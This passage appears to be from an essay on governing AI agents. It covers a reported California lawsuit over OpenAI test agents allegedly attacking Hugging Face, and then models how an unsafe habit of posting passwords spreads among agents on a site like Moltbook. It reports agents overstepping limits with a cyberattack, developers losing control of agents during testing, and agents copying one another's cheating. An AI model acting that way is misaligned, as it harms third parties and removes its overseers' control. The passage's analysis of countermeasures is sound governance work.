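A current lawsuit may clarify what developers should expect of their agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,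 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks abatement, which here means removing the danger to the public.

The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and still tested them without adequate safeguards or oversight, not that it wanted the attack. The California Attorney General says the company should have expected trouble, citing its own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade and signs in the preceding weeks that it allegedly ignored or missed. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have yet to go to trial.

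On this argument, harm counts as foreseeable if its general kind could have been predicted, even if nobody could have predicted which agents would act or when. The music market was predictable in the same limited way. If the court agrees, a developer could not escape liability just because the exact course of events was a surprise. Published research might then also count against developers, because each experiment in which agents copy one another's cheating makes it harder to call such copying unexpected.

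The case will settle less about sites like Moltbook, because OpenAI ran the tests itself and the court does not have to divide responsibility among thousands of owners, several developers and a platform.

### A worked case: passwords in requests for help

Suppose agents on a site like Moltbook begin to paste their full configuration files, including passwords, into requests for technical help. They are copying the requests they have read. This is realistic, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found access keys and other credentials in Moltbook posts. The site's operator could change how it ranks posts, impose a hard limit, post warnings or remove agents.

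The mean-field model allows a rough comparison. Let A be the safe form of request and B the unsafe one, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, so agents lean slightly towards the safe form. If fewer than about 40% of requests are safe, the group moves towards the unsafe form until only 3.5% of requests are safe.

Now let the ranking make each safe request *r* times as visible as an unsafe one. If the feed shows a lead of *M* for the safe form, the odds that an agent writes a safe request are e^(2β(*M* + *h*)). At a steady state, these are also the odds among all requests, and the feed multiplies them by *r*. The displayed lead therefore satisfies

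*M* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*′)], with *h*′ = *h* + ln(*r*)/(2β)

This is the original equation with a stronger preference, so promoting safe requests has the same effect as making the agents favour them more. The unsafe state disappears when *h*′ passes the limit of 0.266, which requires an *r* of about 1.95. A filter that blocks a fraction *f* of unsafe requests has the same effect on the feed as *r* = 1/(1 − *f*). If warnings work, they raise *h* directly. The table shows roughly the minimum each measure must achieve to reverse the convention.

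| Measure | When 70% of requests are unsafe | When 96.5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: visibility of a safe request relative to an unsafe one | 1.22 times | 1.95 times |
| Hard limit: share of unsafe requests blocked | 18% | 49% |
| Warnings: share of agents that choose the safe form when the group is evenly split (60% without warnings) | 68% | 74% |
| Removal: agents using the unsafe form, out of every 100 agents on the site | 25 | 92 |

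The exact numbers depend on β and *h*, which the operator would have to measure. But every intervention is easier early on, and removal becomes impractical once the convention is established.

For passwords, the operator should start with the hard limit. It is the only one of the four that prevents harm immediately without removing anyone, since a password in a low-ranked post is still public. But the filter has to be accurate. If it blocked half of the unsafe requests and 10% of the safe ones, *r* would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, too low to reverse an established convention.

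Changing the ranking works better than filtering for vaguer harms, such as a habit of exaggeration, because a filter would block many legitimate posts. The operator would need its own way to identify the posts to demote, since Moltbook's agents hardly ever downvote. A new ranking also has no effect on agents that read only the newest posts. If the new ranking works, the operator can restore the old one once more than 40% of posts follow the better convention, because the group will then keep moving toward it without help.

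Warnings take little effort, but in Vaid's experiments they worked much better before a cheat was labelled as accepted in the shared record. Some agents may warn others without prompting from the operator. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes such behaviour as useful but unreliable, because it is inconsistent and hard for people to see. The paper proposes formal channels for sending these warnings to human overseers.

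Removing agents makes the most sense if a few owners are planting unsafe requests to collect passwords. Even then, the convention can outlast the agents that started it, and the owners can register new ones. If ordinary agents are copying what they read, removal penalises owners who did nothing wrong. A temporary suspension, as in the market experiment, would do them less harm.

To find the cause, the operator could first change the ranking in a random half of the site's communities. If unsafe requests become rarer only in that half, agents were copying what they saw. If nothing changes in either half, the operator should check whether the instruction file contains an example with a full configuration file, and whether the unsafe requests come only from agents that run on one model or belong to a few owners.
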